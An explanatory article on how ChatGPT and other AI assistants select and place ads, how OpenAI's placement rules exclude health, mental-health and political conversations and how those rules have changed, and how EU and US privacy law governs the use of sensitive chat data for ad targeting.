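# Keeping ads out of health, mental health and political conversations with AI assistants

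## How an AI assistant chooses and shows an ad

Advertising in AI assistants means showing paid messages to people while they talk with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. As on a search engine, the ad depends largely on what the person has just typed. But people tell an assistant much more than they type into a search box. They may describe a symptom or a failing marriage over many messages, and OpenAI has promised to keep ads out of some of these conversations. An assistant's exclusion zone is the set of conversations in which its operator says no ad may appear. The rules that define this zone are called placement rules, and they apply to the conversation regardless of the product advertised.

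### The arrival of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the mixture of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) attributes the reversal to money, citing internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

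The test began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans (Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education) stayed free of ads. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and in the accounts of users who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI's systems predict are under 18.

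OpenAI announced ad pilots for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Free and Go users elsewhere in Europe began seeing ads later that month. They did not at first get personalised ads, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*, so their ads depended on the current chat and not on earlier ones. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue running at $1 billion a year. By then OpenAI had opened its Ads Manager, a tool that lets small businesses buy ads without a salesperson. By late October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*.

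### From conversation to ad

OpenAI's engineers published *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a description of the ad system, on the company's *Engineering* news page on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes set out the sequence of steps the next day. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a person on the free plan who asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad next to the answer.

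One process writes the answer, and another looks for an ad. The ad process has its own models and code so that a failure there does not delay the reply. OpenAI also presents this separation as part of its assurance that ads do not influence answers.

The system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. A chat about stiff mornings and sagging springs can therefore have an embedding close to that of a mattress ad, even if the two share almost no words. The system then uses an index to find the ads whose embeddings are closest to those of the conversation. A full search would take too long, so the index is approximate. It skips most of the comparisons and occasionally misses a good match.

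Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. This step differs most from older search advertising. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as an "orchestrator" that interprets what a person wants over several turns of conversation. If the mattress shopper mentions a small budget in the second message and a bad back in the fourth, both can affect which ads it selects.

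The system then checks the candidates for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Further filters apply the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. These policies presumably include the advertiser rules, which determine what products and businesses may advertise, regardless of the conversation.

An auction, not the language model, picks the winning ad and sets the price. *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, describes it as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the system scores each ad by multiplying its bid by an estimate of its relevance, and the highest score wins. The winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. Suppose a mattress maker bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a furniture chain bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. (OpenAI suggests opening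 bids of $3 to $5 a click; the relevance figures are invented.) The mattress maker scores 2.4 and the chain scores 2.0, so the mattress maker wins with the lower bid and pays 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50 a click.

An ad for a sleep remedy fits best in a conversation where someone describes not sleeping, and the better it fits, the less the advertiser has to bid to win. An auction of this kind does nothing to keep ads away from people in distress, so the exclusion zone has to come from a separate rule.

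After the auction, a final check can still block an ad that the system judges inappropriate or that arrives too late to display. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. The ad then appears below ChatGPT's reply, labelled as sponsored, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link.

Users have limited control over ads. They can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, delete the data that OpenAI holds for advertising, and turn off personalisation. According to OpenAI's help pages, when personalisation is off, the system ignores other chats and past ads but still uses the current thread. The setting therefore does not protect someone who is confiding something painful in that thread. Unless that person has left the ad-supported service, only the placement rule keeps ads away.

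### What advertisers contribute

Advertisers on ChatGPT write context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which their product might be relevant, instead of buying keywords as they would on a search engine. They attach the hints to a group of ads, and the system weighs them along with the ad's text, the linked page and the conversation itself. OpenAI warns advertisers that the hints are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee where an ad will run.

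A hint can describe a situation as easily as a product. The mattress maker might write "people comparing mattresses under $600", which is harmless, or "people who wake up with back pain", which arguably describes its customers better but targets conversations about health. OpenAI's reviewers might not accept the second hint. Still, an advertiser can ask for conversations at the edge of the exclusion zone without intending anything improper, because many needs for ordinary products come up there.

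OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* also recommends making many ads for each product, each with a different angle, so that the system has more opportunities to show them. It recommends text that explains whom the product is for and when it may help. This is sensible advice for products such as mattresses, but it also means that the store of ads contains many descriptions of people's circumstances, which the index can match with conversations in which people describe their own.

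Advertisers that qualify can use a tool called Negative Phrases to keep their ads out of certain conversations. OpenAI offers it for narrow requirements that come from a brand's own policies. An airline, for example, could use it to avoid appearing beside talk of plane crashes. The tool adds little protection for users because it is optional and not open to every advertiser.

### The place of the sensitivity check

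At some point in this sequence, the system has to judge whether the conversation is suitable for ads. OpenAI writes in its *Ad policies* that it considers both the content and the context of a conversation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the company's statement that "placement guardrails" assess whether a conversation is appropriate for advertising. OpenAI does not say in its guidance for advertisers at which step this happens. The steps that EconoTimes lists do not make it clear either, because the filters examine candidate ads, and the last check, which suppresses "inappropriate" ads, could assess the conversation, the ad or both.

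A check at the very start of the process would prevent a conversation that failed it from becoming a search query for ads or being interpreted by an advertising model. If the check came at the end, the user would still see no ad below the answer, but the advertising system would already have processed the whole conversation to sell advertising. Checking each pairing of ad and conversation would be looser still and would not guarantee an ad-free conversation, since it might block a pharmacy ad but allow a grocery ad in the same chat.

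The system drops ads that arrive too late, which suggests a tight time limit on the whole sequence, including the check. Reading a long conversation carefully is slow, so a cautious design would show no ad whenever the check had not finished. The check also has to run again as the conversation continues, because a chat that starts with mattresses may be about something else by the sixth message.

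Two recent changes give the check more to cover. In October OpenAI announced ads with larger pictures, which will at first appear while ChatGPT is generating an image for the user, so the check must also handle image requests. By early November advertisers could also buy ChatGPT ads through Magnite and PubMatic, two companies whose software connects advertisers with publishers. The deals are meant to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* reports that the outside platforms handle budgets, bids and uploads, while OpenAI still decides which ad appears and where. OpenAI therefore remains responsible for the exclusion zone, even as the supply of ads grows.

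### Other assistants

Other assistants besides ChatGPT also have ads. Microsoft has run them in Copilot since 2023, when the product was still Bing Chat, and Google began testing them in 2025 in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as likely sources of growth in AI search advertising, which the research firm eMarketer expects to rise from 0.7% of American search ad revenue to 13.6% in 2029. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would put ads in the answers of its chatbot Grok. Specialised ad networks supply ads to smaller chatbots that have no sales staff. Anthropic has said it does not plan to bring ads into its assistant Claude, as Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* noted in early 2026, though such positions can change within months, as OpenAI's did.

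### How a classifier sorts conversations

A classifier is a model that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. A placement classifier sorts conversations into those that may carry ads and those inside the exclusion zone. It typically gives each conversation a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the conversation is to be sensitive. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks ads in every conversation that scores above it.

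In the mattress example, a woman asks which model under $600 suits a side sleeper. Two messages later she adds that she has been awake at four most nights since her husband left, and that some mornings she cannot see the point of getting up. Most people would call this a sensitive conversation, but most of its words are about foam, springs and prices, and the classifier gives it a sensitivity score of 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, an ad appears beneath the reply. This is a miss, meaning a sensitive conversation that the classifier treats as fit for ads.

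The operator could lower the threshold to 0.3, and the classifier would flag her chat. It would also flag the chat of a man who writes that his old mattress is killing him, which scores 0.35 because of that figure of speech. Blocking ads from his chat is a wrongful block. The user bears the harm of a miss, but the operator loses the price of an ad with a wrongful block, so a company that earns part of its income from ads has some reason to set the threshold high.

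Four numbers describe how well the classifier sorts conversations. Imagine 1,000 conversations that open with a question about mattresses, of which 50 are truly sensitive. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are sensitive, is 5%. Suppose the classifier blocks ads in 60 conversations, 40 of which are sensitive. Its recall, the share of sensitive conversations that it catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of blocked conversations that are sensitive, is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. The classifier missed 10 sensitive conversations, where people saw an ad that the rule forbids, and wrongly blocked ads in 20 others. The fourth number is the threshold. Moving it changes recall and precision but not the base rate.

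A language model that returns yes or no instead of a score makes the same two kinds of mistake, and the same counts apply. These counts all depend on someone first deciding which 50 conversations are sensitive. If one reviewer counts the conversation with the man with the bad mattress as sensitive because he also mentions his back, and another does not, they will report different recall for the same classifier.

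## What OpenAI's rule excludes, and how it has changed

OpenAI defines which ChatGPT conversations are sensitive in its *Ad policies*, a public page that it first published in March 2026 and had revised seven times by 20 November. The page contains both rules about conversations and rules about advertisers, which are easy to confuse.

### Four kinds of restriction

OpenAI restricts healthcare ads on ChatGPT, but it may approve American health insurers case by case and may ask them to prove they are licensed. This is an advertiser rule because it concerns the business and its product.

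If a woman tells ChatGPT that her left hand has been numb for three weeks and that she is frightened, OpenAI's placement rule bars all ads from the conversation. This covers ads for mattresses and meal kits, as well as ads from an insurer that OpenAI has approved as an advertiser. OpenAI states in its help pages for users that it keeps even eligible health advertisers away from "personal health conversations".

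Two days later the same woman asks for a packing list for a trip to Lisbon. Nothing in this conversation is sensitive, so an ad may appear. A targeting rule limits the information about a person that a platform may use to choose ads for them, and it determines whether the system may use what she wrote about her hand to pick the insurer's ad over a suitcase maker's. When personalisation is on, OpenAI's system can draw on past chats and memory, so keeping ads out of Tuesday's conversation does not by itself stop that conversation from affecting which ad she sees on Thursday. OpenAI also promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats or health information, but the insurer can still profit if the system uses that information to choose its ad.

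Suppose the system uses no health information and the insurer asks only to reach adults in Ohio. The system still has to choose which of them see the ad. This automated choice among the people an advertiser allows is called ad delivery, and it can favour some groups even if nobody intends it. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit in which Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. A limit on ad delivery might require an ad to reach rich and poor users at similar rates. A placement rule cannot do this, because the rates can differ even when every ad appears beside a harmless chat.

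Confusing advertiser rules with placement rules makes OpenAI's policy seem looser or stricter than it is. OpenAI's decision to accept health advertisers does not mean that ads may appear beside someone's symptoms. An ad beside a health question also does not prove that OpenAI broke its placement rule. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* makes this point about a count of ads on healthcare prompts, which were commercial queries and not personal accounts of illness. OpenAI accepts no political ads, but even an ad for garden furniture would break the placement rule if it appeared beneath a user's draft of a campaign speech.

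Advertiser rules matter most when the placement classifier misses a conversation. OpenAI refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair and diet pills, and for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". If the classifier misses a chat with a man who cannot pay his rent, debt settlement firms still cannot advertise below the answer, but a lender offering personal loans can if OpenAI has approved it.

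### The two lists

OpenAI sorts the conversations it closes to ads into "brand unsafe contexts" and "sensitive user contexts".

The November version of the brand unsafe list has nineteen entries. Most are subjects that a company would not want its logo to appear next to, such as graphic violence, hate, weapons, terrorism, hacking, piracy, gambling and profanity. Advertisers already use similar lists elsewhere, and OpenAI refers to "widely recognized brand-safety categories". The list also includes political content, which OpenAI defines as advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilisation. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of politics. Separate entries cover contentious social issues and events such as wars and disasters.

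The list of sensitive user contexts has three entries, which concern people's circumstances more than the subject of the chat. One is unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, for instance when it replaces human support. Another is "mental and personal health conversations", by which OpenAI means a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person. The third is personal vulnerability, which covers a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, serious illness, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship.

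The brand safety list protects advertisers from embarrassment, while the list of sensitive user contexts protects users. A health insurer has little reason to be embarrassed by a polite conversation about a new diagnosis, and may be very glad to advertise there. A rule that considered only the advertiser would allow the ad, but the list of sensitive user contexts excludes it for the user's sake.

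No such second rule covers politics. A user who talks through with ChatGPT why she has lost faith in her party is not obviously vulnerable, and OpenAI seems to keep ads away from political content mainly because advertisers dislike controversy. The brand unsafe list also includes "a suicide or self-harm crisis", though such a crisis would presumably count as a sensitive user context as well.

Several entries depend on degree. The health condition must be "sensitive", the distress "significant", the hardship "serious" and the legal jeopardy "urgent". The woman's numb hand probably qualifies, since it could be a sign of something serious. Her hay fever is just as personal, but few people would call it sensitive. The entries also partly overlap. A colleague's cancer does not fit the health entry, which names only the user, family and close friends, but it can fall under personal vulnerability,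 which covers a serious health condition in any real person. OpenAI adds that its examples are not exhaustive and that outcomes depend on content and context, so nobody outside the company can be certain from the lists whether a given conversation is excluded.

### The three tests

OpenAI decides whether a conversation is suitable for ads by considering its subject, whether that subject is central to the discussion, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. It gives no order or weights for these factors.

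Ads can be excluded because of a conversation's subject or because of what the user discloses, and in easy cases the two tests agree. If a user asks ChatGPT to explain the difference between a deductible and a copayment, the central subject is insurance and nobody has mentioned being ill. An ad from the Ohio insurer may appear, and this is probably the kind of conversation the insurer most wants. If the user asks instead which plans cover a brain scan, because her doctor suspects multiple sclerosis, the subject is still insurance, but her disclosure should keep ads out. The subject alone is normally enough to exclude ads from conversations about weapons or gambling, but since the spring of 2026 the exclusion for health has depended mostly on what the user discloses.

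OpenAI qualifies the test of centrality: "A passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible." The rule needs some such allowance because people mention colds, bad knees and sleepless nights while asking about flights and recipes, and a rule that blocked ads in all of these chats would wrongly exclude a great many of them.

A short remark can also be the most serious part of a conversation. A user might spend twenty messages comparing premiums and mention once that the cancer has come back. Judged by length, this is a passing reference, but under the test of disclosure it should be decisive. Under the word "alone", OpenAI can exclude her conversation, and under "not necessarily" it can choose whether to exclude others like it. OpenAI does not state which test takes precedence when they conflict, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about her chat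 and both find support in the policy.

OpenAI's other qualification is that an educational or fictional framing does not automatically make a conversation eligible for ads. Without it, the system might treat a chat as homework or fiction when a user describes her own symptoms as a friend's school project, or finds a lump in her breast and asks the next day for a short story about a woman who finds one. But most students who ask about tumours really are studying. "Not automatically" still allows ads beside a nursing student's revision notes, so the classifier has to infer from the text whether the framing is sincere.

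Together the two qualifications rule out the simplest kinds of classifier. A list of forbidden words would block ads in every chat that contained "cancer", including the one about a horoscope. A model that only labelled topics would file the twenty messages about premiums under insurance and miss any sign of illness in them. To apply OpenAI's tests properly, a classifier has to use the whole conversation to determine who is ill, how seriously, and whether that person is real.

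OpenAI says it shows no ads in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory. This rule depends on a setting, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge what a chat is about, and the rule applies equally to a packing list and a cancer diagnosis. It protects only people who know about it and open a Temporary Chat before they start writing.

### Eight versions of the policy

OpenAI keeps a changelog at the foot of the policy page. Its entries, all from 2026, are short.

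| Version | Month | Change |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | March | First publication |
| v1.1 | April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer closed to ads by default |
| v1.2 | May | New section on how OpenAI applies its standards and responds to violations |
| v1.3 | July | New section on advertisers; clearer list of eligible health and financial categories and markets |
| v1.4 | August | Clarification on housing and job listings |
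| v1.5 | August | Legal services permitted in the US |
| v1.6 | September | Clarification of OpenAI's right to decline ads, including for business or competitive reasons |
| v1.7 | November | More detail on existing placement and advertiser policies |

Most of the entries concern advertisers and their products. The rules changed quickly enough to make some trade press coverage outdated within weeks. On 12 August, Search Engine Journal correctly reported that law firms could not advertise their services, but by the end of the month they could.

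The v1.1 entry changed the exclusions most. Before April, OpenAI by default kept ads out of conversations where the user was seeking medical, legal or financial advice, even if the user had no problem of their own. Since then, it has allowed ads in these conversations unless they are sensitive or fall into another prohibited context. The Ohio insurer's ads can therefore appear alongside general questions about treatments and what they cost.

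OpenAI also tightened the policy's wording by adding personal health conversations to the sensitive contexts it lists. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* found them on the later page but not in a copy saved on 29 April by the Wayback Machine, an internet archive. Jason Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, quoted the new wording from the page as it stood on 9 June.

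The changelog has no separate entry for this addition. If OpenAI published v1.1 on the last day of April, it may have opened general medical advice to ads and excluded personal health by name at the same time. If it published v1.1 earlier in the month, then for a while it allowed ads alongside medical advice without naming personal health as an exception. OpenAI did state in the v1.1 entry that "sensitive conversations" remained ineligible, but it didn't specify what that covered.

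OpenAI describes v1.7 as a clarification, and much of it is. In June the sensitive contexts were "emotionally reliant contexts, mental and personal health conversations, and sensitive user journeys", with little explanation. In November, OpenAI replaced the vaguest of these terms with plainer descriptions of emotional dependence and personal vulnerability. It also published the three tests in their present form and a longer list of brand unsafe contexts, with nineteen entries compared with eleven in Snyder's quotation from June.

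The change to the health entry is more concerning. Under the June wording, a woman describing her hay fever would plainly be having a personal health conversation. Under the November explanation, her condition must also be "sensitive" for the rule to apply, and a low mood must amount to "significant" distress. OpenAI may have applied these limits all along and only written them down in November, so outsiders can't tell whether the explanation clarified the rule or narrowed it.

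### The launch promise beside the policy

At the launch, OpenAI promised to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics without qualifying those topics, and people read the promise broadly. Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI in January 2026 about its newly announced plans. He listed health and mental health among the topics near which no ads would appear, and asked how the company would protect users from manipulation.

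OpenAI's help page for users has a narrower version of the rule. There, OpenAI says ads will not appear in sensitive chats, and lists the topics as "personal health, mental health, or politics". Because of the added word "personal", this version does not cover health questions that aren't about a particular person.

Whether the insurer's ad can appear depends on which text applies. When a user asks how long people usually wait for a knee replacement, the launch promise rules out the ad because the subject is health, but the help page and the November policy both allow it. When a user asks what to take for her own hay fever, the launch promise and the help page bar the ad, but the policy quite possibly does not. On politics, the help page is as broad as the launch promise, and only the policy narrows the subject to advocacy and campaigning.

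OpenAI also makes a firmer commitment to users than to advertisers. It tells users a flat "No", but tells advertisers on its introductory help page only that its safeguards "are designed to prevent" ads in sensitive contexts. The wording for advertisers is more accurate, because no classifier catches everything.

Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI had updated the launch announcement three times by August to add new countries, but had left the sentence about health and politics unchanged. A British user who looked it up that month, when ads reached the United Kingdom, would have found a promise that had not matched the policy since April. Leaving the sentence alone is defensible, because the announcement carries its original date and companies do not usually rewrite old news, but OpenAI had also put a new date at the top, which could suggest that the text was current.

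OpenAI never called the promise permanent. It begins "During our test" and is followed by "We'll expand responsibly as safeguards mature and we learn from this test." Within days, AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* interpreted this as a plan to enter the sensitive subjects later, and noted that OpenAI had not explained what responsible advertising on those subjects would look like. The announcement's closing list of what "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and control for users, but not keeping ads away from health and politics.

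### The case for the April change and the case against

OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew that the change made the policy more precise, and that the company was not widely including ads in medical, legal or financial conversations but might show them there in limited circumstances, when they made sense in context. Christianson's examples of contexts that are not sensitive were general queries about exercise or diet, and recommendations of budgeting or financial education tools in answer to broad questions about money.

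The examples are reasonable. Someone who asks how many times a week a beginner should run has told ChatGPT almost nothing about herself, and an ad for running shoes does her no evident harm. A strict reading of the February promise would have barred ads from that chat, costing OpenAI money without protecting anyone.

But running plans and budgeting apps are the mildest cases the new rule allows. OpenAI removed a default and left the rest to judgement. The policy does not say that ads in medical conversations will be rare or limited to subjects like exercise. OpenAI's list of eligible advertisers includes hospitals, medical tests and health insurance, which have more to gain from questions about disease than about exercise.

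Snyder objects to this reliance on judgement. Snyder argues that an exclusion is only as good as its definitions and how consistently a company applies them, especially when the company weighs context instead of imposing a categorical ban. Snyder also asks whether the commitments will survive commercial pressure. The criticism is notable because Snyder is privacy counsel at the NAI, a self-regulatory body for advertising technology companies, and three of its members, Criteo, Kargo and Adobe, already work with ChatGPT's ad programme. The November revision addresses part of the complaint by explaining the terms that Snyder singled out as loose, but it keeps the contextual judgement.

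Holly Dunn, who runs media investment at the advertising agency Havas, told Marketing Brew that the agency had been "pushing" OpenAI to admit pharmaceutical brands and thought it was only a matter of time. OpenAI could admit drug makers by changing only its advertiser rule. The placement rule would still keep their ads out of sensitive user contexts, where drug makers most want to advertise because many of the users have diseases that the companies' drugs treat.

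Another objection applies even if a classifier can find every vulnerable user. In January, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) argued that ads placed beside personalised guidance are likely to influence people more than the same ads would while they browse, because people go to a chatbot for help and trust its answers. If that is right, the advice itself creates part of the risk, even for a healthy person choosing between two insurance plans. The rule before April covered this person because it covered everyone who asked for advice. The present rule is based on illness and distress and does not address trust. The Sydney article predicts this influence rather than measuring it, but identifying sensitive users more precisely would not fix the problem it describes.

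A researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the launch of ads gave a stronger warning in a newspaper essay quoted by AdExchanger. She described users confiding everything from medical fears to religious speculation, and said nobody yet has the tools to understand how ads might manipulate those users, let alone prevent it. The medical fears would now usually count as a sensitive user context. Religious speculation is in neither of OpenAI's lists, unless it becomes a dispute about identity or culture.

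### Rules at other assistants

Google and Microsoft came to AI assistants from search, where companies have long bought ads beside health queries. Google has shown healthcare ads in AI Mode. In a test on 30 June, described by Search Engine Journal, the software company SE Ranking ran 50,032 commercial keywords through AI Mode and recorded 91 healthcare ads from 36 advertisers. Healthcare had the fewest ads of the twenty categories tested, with an ad on 2.64% of its keywords. Because SE Ranking chose keywords for their commercial value, the test did not measure how Google treats someone who describes a symptom. It also did not include Microsoft's Copilot.

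Some medical assistants sell ads in health conversations, where ChatGPT excludes them. Havas told Marketing Brew that its healthcare clients advertise on OpenEvidence, Doximity and DougallGPT, which serve health professionals. A doctor who looks up a patient's drug options there is at work, usually had to apply for access, and is asking about someone else's illness. This suggests that the objection to health ads in ChatGPT has less to do with the subject of health than with the position of the person asking.

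Anthropic's policy for Claude is the simplest rule because it keeps ads out of every conversation. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Anthropic promoted the policy alongside a Super Bowl commercial that seemed to mock OpenAI's plans. According to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, Anthropic reasons that advertising does not belong in conversations that involve long reasoning, problem-solving or sensitive topics. Any chat can become one of these, and with no ads at all, Anthropic does not need a classifier to decide where ads can appear and cannot place one in a sensitive conversation by mistake.

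Meta announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with Meta AI to target ads on its social media platforms, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea, but that it would not use conversations about health, political views or sexual orientation. This promise sounds like OpenAI's, but it is a rule about targeting. If the woman in Columbus asked Meta AI about her numb hand, the rule would prevent Meta from using that conversation to show her an insurer's ad on Instagram, but it does not determine whether an ad may appear beside the conversation itself. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, notes that it is still unclear how Meta will moderate these topics. Like OpenAI, Meta has to recognise conversations about health to keep its promise.

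## Rules on using sensitive information to choose ads

Targeting rules govern whether OpenAI may use what a woman writes about her numb hand to choose her ads later. Many laws restrict what a company may do with sensitive information from a conversation, but hardly any forbid placing an ad beside the conversation itself. Because an assistant chooses ads by interpreting the conversation, targeting rules sometimes also affect where ads can appear.

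### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of personal data in the EU. Its Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing means almost anything a computer can do with data, including collecting and sorting them. The article has ten exceptions. According to Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023), businesses are likely to need two of them, which apply when the person has explicitly consented or has "manifestly made public" the data.

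People can reveal sensitive information, such as a diagnosis, without stating it. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that data can qualify for special protection because of what others can deduce from it. Lithuania required certain people in publicly funded work to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name is not in itself special-category data, but a reader who learns the name of a man's husband can deduce the man's sexual orientation. Pinsent Masons' *Data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data* explains that a deduction or comparison of this kind is enough to bring the data into the special category. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the resulting test, under which Article 9 protects any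 personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about someone.

Under this test, a chat can be health data even if it contains no medical terms. A user who asks for a sugar-free dessert and then how to keep an insulin pen cool on a flight has revealed diabetes without naming it.

Case C-252/21, decided by the CJEU in July 2023, concerned Meta's practice of recording Facebook users' visits to other companies' websites and linking them to their accounts. The Court held that these records can be special-category data too. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* lists gay dating sites, political party websites and health-related websites as examples. The Court also ruled that people do not manifestly make their visits public by going to such sites, so Meta could not rely on the exception for public data. Pressing a "Like" button there makes the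 information public only if the person has deliberately chosen settings that let everyone see it. A private chat is less public than a "Like", so an assistant's operator will normally need explicit consent to use health disclosures for ads.

The Court also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the inferred information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. Conversations with assistants usually mix the two. If a user mentions in a chat about insurance premiums that her cancer has come back, the Court's reasoning probably makes the whole chat health data, even if OpenAI would treat the remark as a passing reference.

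The Court gave little guidance on when browsing becomes sensitive, as Truth on the Market complains. A later ruling, C-21/23 of October 2024, treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them, but it did not specify how probable this must be. Someone who asks about headaches is very slightly more likely than other people to have a brain tumour. If inferences that weak counted, Article 9 would cover most of what people type into an assistant.

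Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special-category data. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health or interests. Unlike the GDPR, the article has no exception for consent. It covers only ads that someone pays the platform to show, so it doesn't apply to hidden influencer marketing, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Checkbox*.

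The DSA's rule on ads based on profiling may also not cover assistants. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public, and private chats are not spread to the public. Even if an assistant counts as a platform, an ad that depends only on the current message may not involve profiling. For example, showing an ad for garden furniture to someone who asks about garden furniture does not require evaluating that person. A system that reads five messages, infers that the user is ill and chooses an ad accordingly is much closer to profiling, and OpenAI's ad model interprets what a person wants over several turns.

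Gross and van Kolfschooten's opinion piece *Advertising to the distressed* argues that the GDPR, the DSA and the EU's AI Act all apply to chatbots, but that none of them directly addresses the use of emotional disclosures for advertising. That is fair to the DSA, but it understates Article 9 of the GDPR, which clearly covers a user's account of her depression. The weakness of Article 9 is more in consent, which a company can request when she signs up and rely on months later, when she is in a much worse state.

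### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend these data laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft would have limited the stronger protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. This would have undone much of both rulings, since a husband's name and a visit to a clinic's website reveal such traits only indirectly. The Commission dropped the change from its final proposal (Skadden, *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules*, 2025). The chair of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

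The package contains a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI systems. In February 2026 the EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), welcomed its aim of covering what they called "incidental and residual" processing, but asked lawmakers to clarify its scope. An ad system that picks a sleep remedy because a user says they cannot sleep is using that disclosure on purpose, so the processing seems hard to call incidental. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a compromise text from May excludes data collected through prompts from the exception as it applies to AI development.

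The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October. They kept the existing definition of personal data and included provisions on sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb objects in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* that companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", which could presumably include ad systems built on language models. But legitimate interest is a legal basis for processing personal data in general. Special-category data also need one of the Article 9 exceptions, so this presumption would not by itself allow companies to use health chats for ad targeting.

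None of this is law yet. The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations over a final text can begin only after that, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until those negotiations finish, Article 9, the Court's broad reading of it and Article 26(3) remain unchanged.

The EDPB and EDPS also asked for the law to favour contextual advertising, which is based on what is on the page, over behavioural advertising, which is based on a record of the person's activity. On a news site this protects readers, because the site can show an ad for running shoes beside an article about marathons without knowing who is reading. In a chat with an assistant, however, the page consists largely of what users have written about themselves. ChatGPT's first ads in Europe were contextual in this sense, but the choice of ad could still depend on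 an illness the user had just mentioned.

### American law

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 9. Its best-known health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, and does not usually cover what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* cites interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support, in which participants often assumed that HIPAA applied.

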